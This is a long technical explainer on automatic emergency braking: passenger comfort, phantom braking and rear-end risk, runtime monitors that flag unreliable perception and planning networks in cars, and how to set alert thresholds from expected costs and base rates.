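| 2.5 m/s² | Gentle braking in the truck example | 11.1 s | 25% |
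| 3.3 m/s² | Median peak for drivers closing in fast after a takeover | 8.4 s | 34% |
| 5 m/s² | Discomfort threshold from five passengers | 5.6 s | 51% |
| 8 m/s² | Emergency braking on a dry road | 3.5 s | 82% |

As a rough guide, most people should find braking below 2 m/s² comfortable if it builds up slowly, and tolerate 3 or 4 m/s² when there is a reason for it. Above 5 m/s², even people used to brisk driving are likely to complain.

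It is harder to say where discomfort becomes alarm, but physical responses give some indication. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, recorded 30 people driving a Toyota Corolla with driver assistance on Dutch roads. Among the events they examined, heart rate and pupil size increased only with strong braking and when the lane departure system steered the car. These signals were not specific enough to identify a single frightening moment reliably.

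An emergency stop can't stay within the comfort limits. If the brakes reach 8 m/s² in 0.4 s, the jerk is 20 m/s³, ten times the acceptable level. At 2 m/s³, the brakes would take four seconds to reach 8 m/s², roughly doubling the stopping distance from 100 km/h. Braking can therefore be comfortable only if the system responds early.

### Why surprise makes it worse

Drivers who press the brake pedal expect the car to slow. Their neck and back muscles tighten just before it does, and their hands are on the wheel. This anticipation is probably also why drivers get carsick less often than their passengers. When the car brakes by itself, the muscles tighten only after the head and body have started to move, so the same deceleration throws people further forward.

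Passengers' discomfort also depends on why the car brakes. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes research that separates discomfort caused by unwanted body movement, such as in a sharp stop, from discomfort caused by a danger outside, such as being too close to the car in front. Braking hard for a van that everyone can see adds the first kind but removes the second. If the road is empty, passengers feel the jolt and look for a danger that isn't there.

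Early braking for an obvious reason can be reassuring. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which 32 people experienced a calm and a more dynamic driving style, with and without a pedestrian. They were far more comfortable with the calm style and no pedestrian than with the dynamic style and a pedestrian. But some said they trusted the car more after it braked in good time for the pedestrian while driving in the calm style.

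That experiment didn't compare an expected hard stop with an equally hard unexpected one. A sound one second before the brakes engage would probably help people brace, but we can only guess how much discomfort it would remove.

### Startled drivers, loose objects and the car behind

A driver startled by automatic braking may make things worse by swerving or by pressing the accelerator, which overrides the braking in many cars. This is most likely when the driver can't see why the car is slowing.

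Seat belts and airbags work best for someone sitting upright and back in the seat. A passenger who is leaning forward to pick something up, or has their feet on the dashboard, is in a bad position when the brakes come on, and a worse one if a crash follows. Braking alone can hurt someone without a belt. At 8 m/s², a person sliding freely off the seat covers half a metre in about 0.35 s and hits whatever is there at 10 km/h, as would a laptop sliding off the back seat.

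The more serious risk is that the vehicle behind will hit the braking car. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 s to react. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², the second car hits it at a relative speed of about 43 km/h, even if the second driver brakes equally hard after reacting. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the second can stop in time by braking at about 5 m/s².

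The evidence on whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) makes a car more likely to be hit from behind is mixed. Cicchino found that cars with a warning and AEB were 20% more likely to be hit from behind than cars without them. Cars with only a warning, or with low-speed AEB, were 12 to 13% less likely to be hit. The newer PARTS mileage study found a 6% decrease for cars with AEB, with a margin of error from 1% to 10%. A more cautious calculation widened that range to include no effect. PARTS also cites a study of pickups that found a decrease.

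The newer result is more convincing because it uses actual mileage and more recent systems, although it couldn't adjust for drivers' ages and covers only two models per manufacturer. It also matters for the main finding, because if AEB caused 20% more rear impacts, the method that uses those impacts as a baseline would exaggerate the benefit. A reported reduction of 49% would really be about 39%. The 50% reduction per mile makes such an exaggeration unlikely.

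Even on Cicchino's figures, automatic braking was worth having. If a car would otherwise hit others as often as it is hit, halving the first risk and raising the second by a fifth leaves 15% fewer crashes in total. When the hazard is real, the driver behind isn't necessarily safer if the car ahead lacks AEB, because a car that runs into a truck stops even more abruptly than one that brakes.

### Braking for nothing

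That defence fails when there is no hazard. The best-documented example is NHTSA's investigation of 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency had about 300 reports of unexpected deceleration when it opened the investigation in 2022, roughly one for every 2,300 cars. Tesla issued software updates early that year. According to Reuters, the agency counted 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the investigation that July.

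Besides the drop in reports, NHTSA judged the hazard to be low because the cars had held their position in their lanes and had not lost enough distance to the vehicle behind to cause a collision. How much distance a car loses depends on how hard and how long it brakes. If it brakes at 3 m/s² for one second, it slows by 11 km/h, and a following driver who takes 1.5 s to react is about 3 m closer by then. If it brakes fully for the whole 1.5 s, the gap shrinks by 9 m and the following car is closing at 43 km/h.

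The falling number of reports is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the cars brake, because drivers complain voluntarily and some may have got used to the problem or given up on reporting it.

These Teslas also weren't included in the 2025 studies of AEB's benefits by NHTSA's Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which used data from nine other manufacturers. PARTS now lists Tesla as a contributor, so future studies could perhaps examine AEB's benefits and drawbacks in the same cars.

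In France, eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint saying that their cars' automatic emergency braking stopped them suddenly and without warning. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that one driver was doing 100 km/h on a motorway, and that the Transport Ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults. These are still allegations, and eleven cases can't show how common the problem is.

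Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the danger of being stationary on a fast road. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes a Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway in the evening when one lorry knocked it into another. In Arizona, a pickup rear-ended another Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway shortly after 3 a.m. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that each car was stationary with a driver assistance system engaged.

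The reasons the cars stopped aren't public, because Tesla redacted the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information. The cars may have braked for a hazard that wasn't there, stopped deliberately because the driver wasn't responding, or stopped because of something the driver did. The crashes are therefore evidence about the danger of stopping in a lane of moving traffic, but they may not be evidence about unneeded braking.

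### When the discomfort is worth it

In a real emergency, hard automatic braking is clearly worth a locked seat belt and spilled coffee. A car that hits a standing truck at 50 km/h and crumples by 60 cm decelerates at about 160 m/s² on average, twenty times as hard as in emergency braking.

AEB rarely prevents a crash for any one driver, though. In the PARTS mileage data, cars without AEB ran into the vehicle ahead about once every 7 million km, counting only police-recorded crashes between two vehicles. If AEB prevents half of these, it prevents one crash roughly every 15 million km. For someone who drives 20,000 km a year, that is one prevented crash in about 700 years.

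If the same car also brakes unnecessarily once a year, there are about 700 unneeded brakings for each crash prevented. Society may still be better off if they are all short and mild. But if even one in 700 causes another driver to hit the car from behind, the system causes as many crashes as it prevents. Ending an unneeded braking early may therefore be as valuable as avoiding it.

Automatic braking won't seem worthwhile to drivers, because they notice only the unneeded braking. Of 1,141 complaints about driver assistance that Ayoub and colleagues found in NHTSA's database, nearly a quarter contained terms for automatic braking, more than for any other feature. They also cite a study in which drivers had turned off the lane departure warning in 67.2% of the vehicles observed, because of false alarms and a lack of trust. The share of vehicles with AEB turned off is probably much lower, since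 AEB acts so rarely, but these studies don't report it. It may also depend on the car's settings. PARTS notes that some systems let the driver choose the setting, and that systems differ in whether they start up on, off or in the driver's last setting.

Almost every new car in the United States now has AEB, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), even though NHTSA wants to delay the federal requirement from 2029 to 2031. The benefit now depends on how readily the system brakes and whether people leave it on. If a system prevents 50% of crashes when it is on, but one driver in five finds it annoying and switches it off, it prevents 40% overall. If a system that brakes less readily prevents 45% when it is on, and only one driver in fifty switches it off, it prevents 44% overall.

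## Building a signal that shows when learned software is unreliable

The crash figures for automatic braking mostly describe cars whose sensors worked while the driver made a mistake. If the learned component makes the mistake, the car first has to detect it, using a runtime monitor. Usually several times a second, the monitor reduces data from the learned component or its surroundings to one number and compares that number with a cut-off. In most designs the number rises with risk, so a high number means the component is less trustworthy.

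### Why a network's own confidence misleads

The cheapest signal would be the confidence that a neural network already attaches to its answer. A network that sorts objects into classes, such as car, lorry and pedestrian, first gives each class a raw score f. A formula called *softmax* then turns the scores into percentages:

confidence in class k = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, 24% and 9%. The percentages always add up to 100%, even when the object is a horse-drawn carriage and belongs to none of the network's three classes. The formula depends only on the gaps between the scores. If the scores grow tenfold, to 20, 10 and 0, the gaps do too, and confidence in the first class rises from 67% to 99.995%.

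Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that unfamiliar input can make a network highly confident. Their proof covers networks built from ReLUs, a common component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into regions, and within each region the class scores follow a straight-line formula. If almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the scores keep growing and confidence in one class approaches 100%, even though nothing in the training data resembled it. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the gaps still grow without limit.

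The proof doesn't apply directly to camera images, because a pixel can't get brighter than white. But the paper also cites many reported cases of networks giving confident answers about images very different from any in their training data.

Retraining can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over the classes when shown noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that outweighs the real ones on inputs far from the training data. But a carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier may not be able to retrain it, in which case it needs a monitor that works from outside the software.

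### Rebuilding the camera image

One such monitor checks whether the camera image looks like the images from normal driving. It uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. After training on normal scenes only, it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned this into a monitor called SelfOracle. Its score is the *reconstruction error*, the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

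error = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

N is the number of pixel values (width times height times three colours). The error varies even in normal driving, so the next step is to fit a curve to the errors from normal scenes and find the value that only a chosen share of them exceed. In the paper's example, the average error is about 0.038, and the fitted curve puts 1% of normal images above about 0.065. The monitor then averages the error over the last few frames so that a single odd image doesn't set it off.

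The test ran three steering networks, trained in good conditions, in a driving simulator where rain, snow, fog and darkness came and went. An alarm counted as timely only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the track. With the alarm threshold set to give 5% false alarms in normal conditions, the best version gave a timely alarm in 405 of 526 cases, or 77%. It also gave 1,027 false alarms in the bad conditions, so nearly three in four of its alarms there were wrong.

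Four seconds is a useful amount of notice. The monitor did almost as well six seconds ahead, but according to the paper, this may be partly because the simulated weather worsened smoothly. Fog on a real road may also thicken gradually, but low sun after a bend appears suddenly.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach monitors how the network processes the image instead of the image itself. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that takes a layer close to the output and records 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one. After training, the designer runs the training images through the network again and stores, for each class, the patterns from the images that the network classified correctly.

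On the road, the monitor compares the current pattern p with the stored patterns for the class that the network has just chosen. It counts the positions in which two patterns differ, which is called the *Hamming distance* H, and gives an alarm if even the closest stored pattern is too far away:

alarm if min H(p, p′) > γ, over all stored patterns p′

With three neurons, a stored pattern of 001 and γ = 1, the monitor accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000, and flags everything else.

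The choice of γ matters a great deal. The table shows the results for a network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of them wrong. The last column can be calculated from the other columns and that error rate.

| Differences allowed (γ) | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
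| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Raising γ makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but most errors then go undetected. Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to a network that picks out the vehicle ahead on a motorway, a task very close to the problem with the van, but report no results for it.

A finer-grained version replaces the ones and zeros with the neurons' actual values and estimates how common such a combination was in training. The score is −log p(z), where z is a summary of the values and p(z) is its estimated probability density, so rare combinations score high. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* on a network that maps the lanes around the car. They counted a frame as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. Given one failed frame and one good frame at random, the best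 version scored the failed one higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Learning from past failures

The monitors described so far are built without examples of failure. If a designer has recorded enough failures, usually in simulation, a small model called a *probe* can learn which signs come before them. For the lane-drawing network, a probe that read the same kind of internal values raised the 73% figure to 78%.

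Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built a probe for complete driving models, which turn camera images into a planned path. It reads the model's internal data on other road users, the car itself and the road, and gives each item a risk score ℓ. It then combines the N scores with a formula that lies between the average and the maximum:

combined risk = τ × log[(1/N) × Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)]

The highest scores count most, and the setting τ controls by how much. A plain average would hide one dangerous cyclist among thirty harmless parked cars.

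The probe learned to predict collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and route departures within the next two seconds. With false alarms in under 5% of harmless moments, it caught between 50% and 73% of these events, depending on the driving model. The paper's average lead time counts misses as zero. Dividing it by the share of events caught gives 1.4 to 1.7 seconds of warning for those events. An attentive driver needs about that long just to react, which leaves no time to brake, so a signal like this is better suited to triggering an automatic response than to asking the driver to take over.

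Those figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the cut-offs came from the same routes as the test. With cut-offs fixed beforehand, a much simpler monitor did better than the probe on one of the three driving models, catching 60% of events compared with 44%. That monitor only measures how much the planned path changes from one moment to the next.

Advani and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs internal data. For the lane-drawing network, a monitor that used only the finished lanes ranked failures correctly 82.5% of the time, compared with 78% for one that used internal data. For a path-planning model, a monitor that used the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 92%, compared with 87% for internal data. Adding the internal data to either monitor brought no measurable improvement. This result covers only two systems, on recorded drives, but it suggests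 that carmakers may be able to monitor a supplier's software without access to its internal data.

### Disagreement between networks

A designer can also train several networks for the same task, each from a different random starting point, and measure how far their answers spread. If M networks estimate the distance to the van as d₁ to d_M, with an average of d̄, the score is

spread = √[(1/M) × Σ (dₘ − d̄)²]

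Suppose five networks estimate the van's distance as 58, 60, 61, 59 and 62 metres. The average is 60 metres and the spread is 1.4 metres. In the glare, they might give 38, 60, 85, 52 and 65 metres. The average is still 60 metres, but the spread is now 15 metres, which you couldn't tell from any single network's output.

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, credit the best-known version, deep ensembles, to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing power of one. Another method runs one network several times, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time. This saves memory but still takes several runs.

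Either way, the networks have usually learned from the same recordings. If those contained few vans against a low sun, all five may miss the van and agree that the road is empty. Hein and colleagues cite research that found both methods useful on familiar input but unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar input.

### Forecasting a safety measure

Many errors in learned software don't make the car unsafe. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. They therefore forecast whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule, regardless of whether the learned component is right.

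Their main example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself while taxiing on a runway, and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The safety measure at time t is

y(t) = |distance from centreline| − 5 m

It is negative while the aircraft is safe. The forecaster takes the recent values of y, the recent outputs of the learned component, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. From these it predicts y for each of the next h time steps, and the monitor gives an alarm if

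max[y(t+1), …, y(t+h)] ≥ 0

An aircraft 4.2 metres off the line has a y of −0.8. If the forecasts for the next three seconds are −0.5, −0.1 and 0.3, the alarm goes off now, up to three seconds before the violation.

The forecaster gives a range for each value, and a cautious designer uses the upper end. In a second test, with a simulated car keeping to its lane, the best forecaster missed about 56 violations and gave 13 false alarms when it used the middle of the range. When it used a value high enough that the true one should exceed it only once in 200 times, it missed 2 violations and gave 97 false alarms.

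For the van, the measure could be a minimum safe gap minus the actual gap, but the study didn't test distance to a vehicle ahead. The simulator always provided the true distance from the centreline, whereas a car would have to measure the gap to the van. If its only sensor for that is the dazzled camera, the forecast starts from a wrong number. Three seconds is also short. In the earlier example of a truck standing in the lane, even a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needed an alert 5 seconds before impact.

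### Comparing stated reasoning with the planned path

Some recent driving models produce a sentence of reasoning with each planned path, for example that the car should move left to avoid a bin. This makes a new check possible, because a path that doesn't match its sentence suggests that something has gone wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tried this check on 150 sentence-and-path pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA.

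The monitor first converts the path into a list of positions and speeds, then uses a map to work out how far each position is from the centre of the lane. A language model then scores how well the sentence matches the path on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 triggers the alarm.

The map's lane data was important. In one case, the judge wrongly flagged a path without it. The sentence called for a small move to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of where the car had been pointing. The road curved right, and the car had moved left within its lane.

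People had first removed the 50 pairs in which the sentence itself was unreliable, usually because it described something that wasn't there. The path didn't match the sentence in 26 of the remaining 100 pairs. With Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, the monitor caught 21 of these 26 and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 that matched. Without the lane data, it caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15.

A mismatch is an imperfect sign of danger. The monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A version of SelfOracle adapted to the same simulator flagged three of the unsafe paths at best. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SelfOracle is designed to detect strange images rather than bad plans, and it may do better in its original setting.

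Speed is also a problem. Alpamayo makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, but one of the more accurate judges took 3.75 seconds per plan. A car at 100 km/h travels 104 metres in that time. A specialised judge took only 0.1 seconds but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. There is also no automatic way yet to remove the unreliable sentences, which made up a third of the total.

### Measuring how hard the controller is working

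*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) takes its signal from the controller, which chooses the steering and braking. The controller is an optimiser rather than a learned component. At every step, it searches for the movement that makes the best progress while keeping a minimum distance from each obstacle. The same calculation produces a number λ for each obstacle, which shows how much better the car could do if that obstacle's minimum distance were slightly smaller. When λ is large, the obstacle is forcing the controller to choose a movement it would otherwise avoid.

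For a car heading straight at an obstacle, the paper gives an exact formula. Here d is the gap, d_min the minimum gap, v the speed, Δt the length of one step and γ a setting for how fast the gap may shrink:

a_safe = (2/Δt²) × [γ(d − d_min) − vΔt]

λ = max(0, a_wanted − a_safe)

The first line gives the highest acceleration that is still safe, and λ is how far the controller's intended acceleration exceeds that limit. With the paper's settings (Δt = 0.05 s, γ = 0.35, d_min = 0.6 m), a small model car that is 1 metre from an obstacle and set to hold its speed has a λ of zero at 2 m/s. At the same distance but 3 m/s, a_safe is −8 m/s², so λ is 8.

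The complete signal adds up these numbers over all obstacles i and all steps k of the plan, and gives later steps less weight:

S = Σ 0.95ᵏ × λ(i,k) × Δb

Δb is a constant that sets the units. In each of six pairs of simulations, another car cut in along the same path, once with the neighbouring lane free and once with it blocked. The signal stayed at zero when the lane was free and rose to about 14 when it was blocked, so the signal reflects how hard it is to escape, not just how near the other car is.

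The main test ran 2,000 scenarios with crossing traffic and a simulated one-tenth-scale car. The car had 309 crashes that braking could have prevented. The stress alarm came in time in 213 of these, compared with 146 for a set of 15 detectors based on distance, time to collision and similar measures. Only the stress alarm was in time in 85 cases. When Chahine and colleagues replayed those 85 with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the car avoided the collision in 82.

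That result is weaker evidence than it seems because the experiment has no control condition. As noted in the paper, the replays should also have included the same full braking at moments when there was no alarm. All 85 scenarios originally ended in a crash with a vehicle crossing at constant speed, so almost any hard braking beforehand might have prevented the crash by delaying the car's arrival at the point of collision. If braking at arbitrary moments had avoided only 40 of the 85 crashes, the alarm's timing would clearly have helped, but if it had avoided 80, the timing would have made little difference.

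The figure of 82 also results partly from the selection. An alarm counted as in time only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before what a separate calculation gave as the last moment at which braking could still work. The replays therefore mostly confirm that this calculation was right.

System errors pose a more basic problem, because the controller can only act to avoid obstacles on its list. If perception has lost the van, there is no λ for it, and the stress signal stays at zero until the crash.

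### Checking that a 10% risk means 10%

Some monitors give their score as a probability, such as a 10% risk that the component will lose track of a vehicle within five seconds. The score is *calibrated* if about 10% of the moments scored at 10% end in such a failure. To check this, a designer collects many scored moments from drives that the monitor hasn't learned from, groups them by score, and counts the failures in each group. The numbers in this table are invented.

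| Risk score | Moments | Failures expected | Failures observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 110 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 98 | 9.8% |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 90 | 45% |

The first two rows are fine, because chance can easily move a count of 100 up or down by 10 or 20. The difference in the last row is 30, but chance would explain a difference of only about 13. This monitor understates the risk when the risk is highest. The designer could correct this by replacing a score of 30% with 45%, ideally after confirming the 45% figure on more data.

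The moments need to be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second captures 50 moments in the five seconds before one failure. Counting them as 50 failures would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Taking one moment from each stretch of road is safer.

A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless. If 1% of all moments end in failure, a monitor that always gives 1% is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a dangerous moment from a safe one. A monitor can also rank moments well even when its scores can't be read as probabilities. For example, the scores from the probe in *SRP* aren't comparable from one driving model to another.

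Calibration also holds only in conditions like those in which it was checked. SelfOracle's cut-off has a similar limit, although it sets a false-alarm rate rather than a probability of failure. When set for 5% false alarms, it gave 4.6% in normal conditions but 11.9% in unfamiliar weather and light. When set for 1%, it gave 0.2% and 5.2% respectively. A designer should therefore make a separate table for each of night, rain and low sun, and be suspicious of the score in any condition that has no table.

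### Blind spots, harmless surprises and empty roads

A monitor that flags unfamiliar input is useful only to the extent that the software tends to make mistakes on such input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this link is weak. In one of their examples, a network classifies small photographs with 93.7% accuracy, and it still gets 80.4% right when they brighten the photographs by a factor of two.

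Suppose half the images are normal and half are brightened, and a monitor flags every brightened image and no normal ones. Only about one in five of its alarms would concern an actual error by the software. It would also miss about a quarter of the errors, because those occur in normal images. Guérin and colleagues conclude that designers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches rather than by how well it recognises unusual input.

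The monitor may also miss the same things as the component it checks, especially if both use the same camera or were trained on the same recordings. The next table is a reasoned guess, not a test result, about how each type would apply to the van from the opening example.

| Monitor | Low sun washes out the image | Clear image, but the network misses the van |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Probably gives an alarm, unless glare was common in training | Probably silent |
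| Activation patterns | May give an alarm | Silent if the pattern resembles an empty road |
| Trained probe | Depends on whether similar failures were in its training data | Same |
| Several networks | Gives an alarm if some still detect the van | Same |
| Forecast of the gap | Works only if another sensor measures the gap | Same |
| Reasoning against path | Silent if both assume an empty road | Same |
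| Dual Stress | Silent | Silent |

The monitors that judge the plan do worst here, because a plan can be sensible for the road the software has detected even when that detection is wrong. They are better at catching a bad decision about a vehicle the system can locate. A car that must handle both problems probably needs one monitor for the input and another for the plan.

Even a perfect monitor of the network's reliability wouldn't show whether there is anything to hit. Suppose it correctly gives a 10% risk that the network would miss a vehicle ahead, and that a vehicle is close enough to matter 2% of the time on this stretch of road. If the two are unrelated, the chance of an undetected vehicle in the car's path is 0.2%. The driver can check for one by looking at the road, but automatic braking needs a sensor that doesn't share the network's failure.

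## Setting the threshold for an alert

The car alerts the driver or brakes when a monitor's score crosses a threshold. A low threshold gives the driver more time but also produces more false alerts. Jones and Hansman (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describe this as a fundamental trade-off for collision warnings, and it applies equally to the trustworthiness signal. The right threshold depends on how harmful false alerts are compared with late or missed ones.

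### The expected cost of each choice

At any moment the car can do nothing, alert the driver or brake hard. Let p be the probability of a crash if the car does nothing. An attentive driver may notice the danger without help, so p is lower for that driver than for one who is reading a message.

Take some invented costs: 1,000 for a crash, 1 for an alert and 20 for an automatic hard stop, which covers the fright and the risk from behind. Suppose also that the driver averts 70% of crashes after an alert, and that automatic braking averts 90%. The average cost of each choice is then

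do nothing: 1,000p

alert: 1 + 0.3 × 1,000p = 1 + 300p

brake: 20 + 0.1 × 1,000p = 20 + 100p

Alerting has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when 1 + 300p is less than 1,000p, which means p is above 1/700, or about 0.14%. Braking has a lower expected loss than alerting when 20 + 100p is less than 1 + 300p, which means p is above 19/200, or 9.5%.

| Crash probability | Do nothing | Alert | Brake | Cheapest |
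|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 20.1 | Do nothing |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 21 | Alert |
| 5% | 50 | 16 | 25 | Alert |
| 20% | 200 | 61 | 40 | Brake |

If the driver averts only 20% of crashes after an alert, the cost of alerting becomes 1 + 800p. Alerting is then better than doing nothing when the crash probability is above 0.5%, and braking is better than alerting above 19/700, or about 2.7%. At a crash probability of 5%, the car should now brake. When a driver is less likely to respond, the car should therefore brake sooner and alert less often, because each alert is less likely to prevent a crash. With these costs, if the driver averts fewer than 4.5% of crashes, alerting never has the lowest cost.

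A designer with better figures can put them into the general rule. If an alert costs A, a hard stop B and a crash C, and the driver averts a share d of crashes and braking a share b, then

alert if p > A / (d × C)

brake if p > (B − A) / [(b − d) × C]

The second line assumes that braking prevents more crashes than the driver does, and both lines assume that alerting has the lowest cost in some range. The thresholds depend only on the ratios between the costs. If a crash costs 10,000 instead of 1,000 and the other costs stay the same, both thresholds fall to a tenth of what they were.

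The rule depends on p, the probability of a crash, which a monitor of the learned component doesn't estimate. In the earlier example, a 10% risk that the network would miss a vehicle meant only a 0.2% chance of an undetected vehicle in the car's path, because the road was usually empty. At 0.2%, the expected loss is 2.0 for doing nothing and 1.6 for alerting, so an alert is only just worthwhile. If the driver would have seen half of those vehicles anyway, p is only 0.1% and the car should not alert. In both cases, braking hard on this signal alone would be a bad choice.

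### If the car can still brake later

Real systems can alert the driver first, wait to see whether the driver responds, and brake later if the danger remains. Being able to brake later also changes the alert threshold.

Suppose the system can tell for certain by the later moment whether a crash is coming, and braking then still averts 90% of crashes. A car that waits and then brakes has an average cost of p × (20 + 100), or 120p. A car that alerts first needs to brake in only 30% of the cases where a waiting car would, so its average cost is 1 + 36p. The early alert is worthwhile only if 84p is more than 1, which puts the threshold at about 1.2% instead of 0.14%.

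A car that can reliably brake automatically later can therefore give fewer early alerts. But this works only if the braking system can still detect the hazard. When low sun blinds the only camera, the car can't count on automatic braking, and the alert threshold goes back down to 0.14%. A car with a separate radar should probably use a different threshold from a car with only cameras, even if their monitors are identical.

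### Why nearly all alerts can be false

Suppose the learned component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours of driving, and a monitor catches 90% of these failures but also gives one false alarm an hour. In 1,000 hours, the monitor gives on average 0.9 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,100 is real.

Someone who drives 20,000 km a year at an average of 50 km/h spends 400 hours at the wheel. With one false alarm an hour, that driver would get 400 a year, but only one real alert every two or three years. They would very likely stop looking up when the alarm sounded before a real alert came.

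This is the *base-rate problem*. When an event is rare, most of even a good detector's alarms are false. Catching every failure instead of 90% of them would barely help, since only one alert in 1,000 would be real. If the monitor still caught 90% of failures but gave only one false alarm every ten hours, one alert in 112 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, it could give only one false alarm in about 1,100 hours.

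The cost rule sets a less demanding target, but the monitor still misses it. Even if every dangerous failure would lead to a crash, one real alert in 1,100 means a crash probability of about 0.09%, which is below the 0.14% threshold. Over 1,000 hours, the alerts would save 630 in crashes and cost 1,001 in interruptions. The monitor would break even at just under 630 false alarms per 1,000 hours, if drivers kept responding as well as before.

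A false-alarm rate given as a percentage can hide how many false alarms there are. A monitor that makes a decision every three seconds makes 1,200 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% means 60 false alarms an hour. A designer should always ask for the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving.

Collision warning systems have achieved fewer than one false alarm an hour. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a warning system on. They got about one warning per 100 miles, including 0.45 false alarms. At an average of 80 km/h, that is one false alarm every four or five hours. Even so, most of the other warnings probably didn't prevent a crash. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite data from everyday driving showing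 that only a small proportion of warnings come before a near-collision.

### What detectors achieve on real roads

Few studies report false alarms per hour, but *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. This benchmark, first released in April 2026, contains recordings of ordinary people driving their own cars. In nearly all of them, openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, handled the steering alongside the car's own cruise control. The task is to predict from five seconds of data whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds.

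The best model caught 27% of takeovers at one false alarm every two hours, 28% at one an hour and 30% at two an hour, so allowing more false alarms hardly helped. For the takeovers it caught, the median time from the first alarm to the switch-off was 3.0 seconds, the longest the test could record.

These figures overstate the model's performance, because its input included the driver's own use of the pedals and steering wheel. In many cases it was detecting a takeover that had already begun. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed those signals and cut off the data at least one second before the driver's first action. The best model then caught only two of 92 takeovers at one false alarm an hour. Longer recordings and larger models made little difference, so better results probably require other information, such as where the driver is looking, rather than more computing power.

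Takeovers are also common, which makes the detector look more precise than it would be for rare failures. The main test included 217 takeovers in about 16 hours. The detector caught 28% of them, or about 61, and gave about one false alarm an hour, or 16 in total, so nearly four out of five alarms were right. At the same rates, if failures happened once in 1,000 hours, only about one alarm in 3,600 would be right.

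Wang and Zhou tested an alarm for the narrower situation of a car closing on the vehicle ahead while the assistance is on. Their model uses the closing speed, the looming and the *excess looming*, which is how much faster the gap is closing than it would be if a typical driver had been in control for the last second. It doesn't use the driver's inputs. They applied it to 308 approaches in which the assistance switched off within three seconds of the start, and to 1,268 in which it didn't switch off.

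| False alarms, as a share of approaches without a switch-off | Switch-offs detected | Detected at least 1 s early | Median lead when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% | 1.00 s |
| 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% | 1.25 s |
| 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% | 1.25 s |

A lead of 1.25 seconds is too short for an alert to help most drivers, who need about that long to react. It might be enough for the car to prepare its brakes.

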